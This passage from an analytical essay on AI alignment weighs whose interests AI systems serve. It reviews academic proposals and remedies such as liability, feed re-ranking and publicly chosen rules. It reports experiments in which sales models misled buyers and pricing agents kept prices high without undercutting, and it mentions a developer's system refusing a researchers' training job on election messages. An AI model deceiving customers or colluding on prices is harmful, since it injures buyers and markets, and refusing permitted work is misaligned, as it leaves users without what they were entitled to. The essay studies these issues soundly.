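Many researchers use "alignment" to mean that an AI system does what someone intends. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, defines it more broadly as a relation among the system, its user, its developer and society. Under this definition, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of the four at the expense of another.

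This describes Twitter's feed well, since the feed favoured the company over its users and the public. It fits the pricing agents less well. Each agent only looked for a profitable price, as any shopkeeper may, and the harm came from having two of them in the same market. The word "disproportionately" also does not specify how much an operator may gain at other people's expense.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Joe Edelman and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system perfectly aligned with its operator can still do damage if the operator's goals conflict with other people's, so AI systems and institutions have to be aligned together. It also proposes replacing simple preferences with "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and so can distinguish a lasting value from a passing urge.

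The pricing experiment strongly supports Edelman and colleagues' first claim, because a better understanding of what the firms wanted would not have lowered anyone's prices. The Twitter audit partly supports the second, since clicks were a bad guide to what users said they wanted. But their work mainly sets out a research programme, and the experiments support their diagnosis more than their remedy.

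Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, proposes building the check into the system. Before the system acted, a separate layer would have to specify how far ahead consequences were being counted, whose welfare was being counted, and which losses were irreversible. Such a layer might have made the sales models account for misled buyers. Someone would still have to decide how much those buyers' losses mattered, and Chang leaves that decision to "legitimate" human governance.

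In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken that governance. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems do the work and produce the revenue, institutions lose much of their reason to care how people fare, like Olson's ruler who has no share in his subjects' income. This could happen even if no AI system ever disobeyed anyone. People would still have votes, but they could no longer back them up by going on strike.

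The law professor Michael Livermore makes a related argument in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review). He thinks a liberal state depends on officials who argue with their superiors, delay orders and sometimes refuse them, but an algorithm "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders". Better algorithms would worsen the problem, because governments would find it harder to justify keeping people in those jobs.

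The experiments offer limited evidence about such a long-term change. They do show that Livermore's description is too strong for current models, since Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion in a game where its only task was to make money. But its developer can change how often it refuses, and a government that trained its own model could try to remove the refusals altogether, which would be easier than changing a human official's conscience.

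### The case for serving users within the law

The opposing view is that an AI system should do what its user wants within the law, and that law, competition and politics should handle harm to others. The economist Milton Friedman made a similar argument about companies in 1970. He said that a manager who spends shareholders' money on social aims is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for people voters can remove. He wanted companies to pursue profit in open competition, "without deception or fraud".

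His argument applies more strongly to AI developers, because one company's decisions about what its model will do can affect hundreds of millions of people it never consulted.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou counted populism as a form of misalignment, including a candidate's promise to stand against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". They argue that such language oversimplifies politics and erodes trust in institutions, but many voters would call it ordinary campaigning. If a developer trained its models to avoid this language, it would restrict one style of politics for every candidate who used the models. OpenAI already exercises some of this power. When El and Zou tried to train one of its models on election messages, the company's system rejected the job, though they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

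Much of the behaviour found in the experiments is also wrong under Friedman's rule. American law forbids deceptive selling and price cartels, so a system that misdescribes goods or fixes prices with a rival is not serving its user within the law. The two sides agree about what the system should do in these cases. The difficulty is getting it to comply, and telling the sales models to be truthful was not enough to achieve this.

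The view is much weaker when applied to prices. Under American law a cartel generally requires an agreement, and firms that only watch and respond to each other's prices have not made one. Competition cannot fix this, because it has already broken down. Politicians could change the law, but customers who have never seen the lower price have no particular reason to complain.

Joseph Heath's standard, that a firm should not profit from market failures even where the law permits it, would close part of this gap. A developer who followed it would train pricing agents so that the risk of a price war does not stop them from undercutting competitors. This requires much less of the developer than deciding what society values, because it relies on society's reason for letting firms compete. The standard would not settle what an AI system should do about populist speeches.

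### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues tried ranking the posts they had collected by whether users said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility, but it also tended to remove posts from the other political side, so it might strengthen echo chambers. This ranking measures users' interests better but still gives no weight to the interests of non-users, whereas some other remedies change whose interests the system counts.

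Simply removing the ranking has had disappointing results. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent much less time on the sites and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change measurably.

Targeting hostility directly seems to work better. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic conduct warmed users' feelings towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The change is small, but the researchers compare it to about three years of change in the country as a whole. Less hostility benefits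 people outside the feed as well as its users. But someone has to define hostility, which again raises the objection that nobody gave developers this power.

### Making operators pay

Liability raises *γ* by making the operator pay for harm. If every misled buyer in the shop example could recover her loss, the shop would pay £1,500 to gain £600 and would go back to honest pitches. But if only one buyer in ten claims, the shop expects to pay £150 and keeps a net gain of £450. To remove that gain, at least four in ten would have to claim, or courts would have to award several times the loss, as in Becker's account of fines for offenders whom the police seldom catch.

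Germany tested something similar on social media platforms. From 2018 it could fine them up to €50 million if they failed to remove clearly illegal posts promptly. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts about refugees became less inflammatory. Hate crimes against refugees also fell more where more people used far-right social media, though the effect was modest, at about 1 percent for each standard deviation of use. A fine for leaving illegal posts up, with none for taking lawful ones down, also encourages platforms to remove too much.

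Liability for prices is harder to design. A 2025 settlement between the US Justice Department and RealPage, whose software recommends rents, limits the company's use of competing landlords' private data. That rule would not have applied to the agents in the pricing experiment, which used only their own records and prices that both firms could see. Still, officials seem unwilling to accept ignorance as an excuse. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad, of the department's antitrust division, said in May 2026, as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

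Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang (2024) proposed a test that needs no evidence of intent or agreement. It uses a seller's records to check whether the seller could have earned more by charging different prices, given what its rivals charged at the time. A firm would fail if it kept its price at 1.92 and earned 34 when it could have earned 41 by undercutting. Regulators who used the test would be treating the failure to cut prices as the offence, so they would also catch a cautious human shopkeeper unless the law exempted her.

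### Objectives that the public sets

The public could choose some of a model's principles in advance rather than penalise operators afterwards. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the publicly guided model showed less bias than the other on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

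This is encouraging evidence that rules drawn from the public need not make a model less useful. But Anthropic merged the public's statements into a set of principles and was free to ignore them, and all the participants were American. The tests covered only answers to questions, not jobs such as setting prices. Rules that make a model polite and unbiased towards its customers may not affect what it charges them.

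Elected governments have a better claim than companies to set objectives for everyone, but they are operators too. Albania has announced that an AI system will choose its public suppliers, to reduce corruption. The Regulatory Review considers this one of the more defensible uses because most procurement is a technical matter. It also warns that a governing coalition could use fixed criteria, even seemingly neutral ones, to cut off contracts that local officials might have used to build support for its rivals. In Australia, the government set the objective for Robodebt, which harmed citizens who had little influence over that government.
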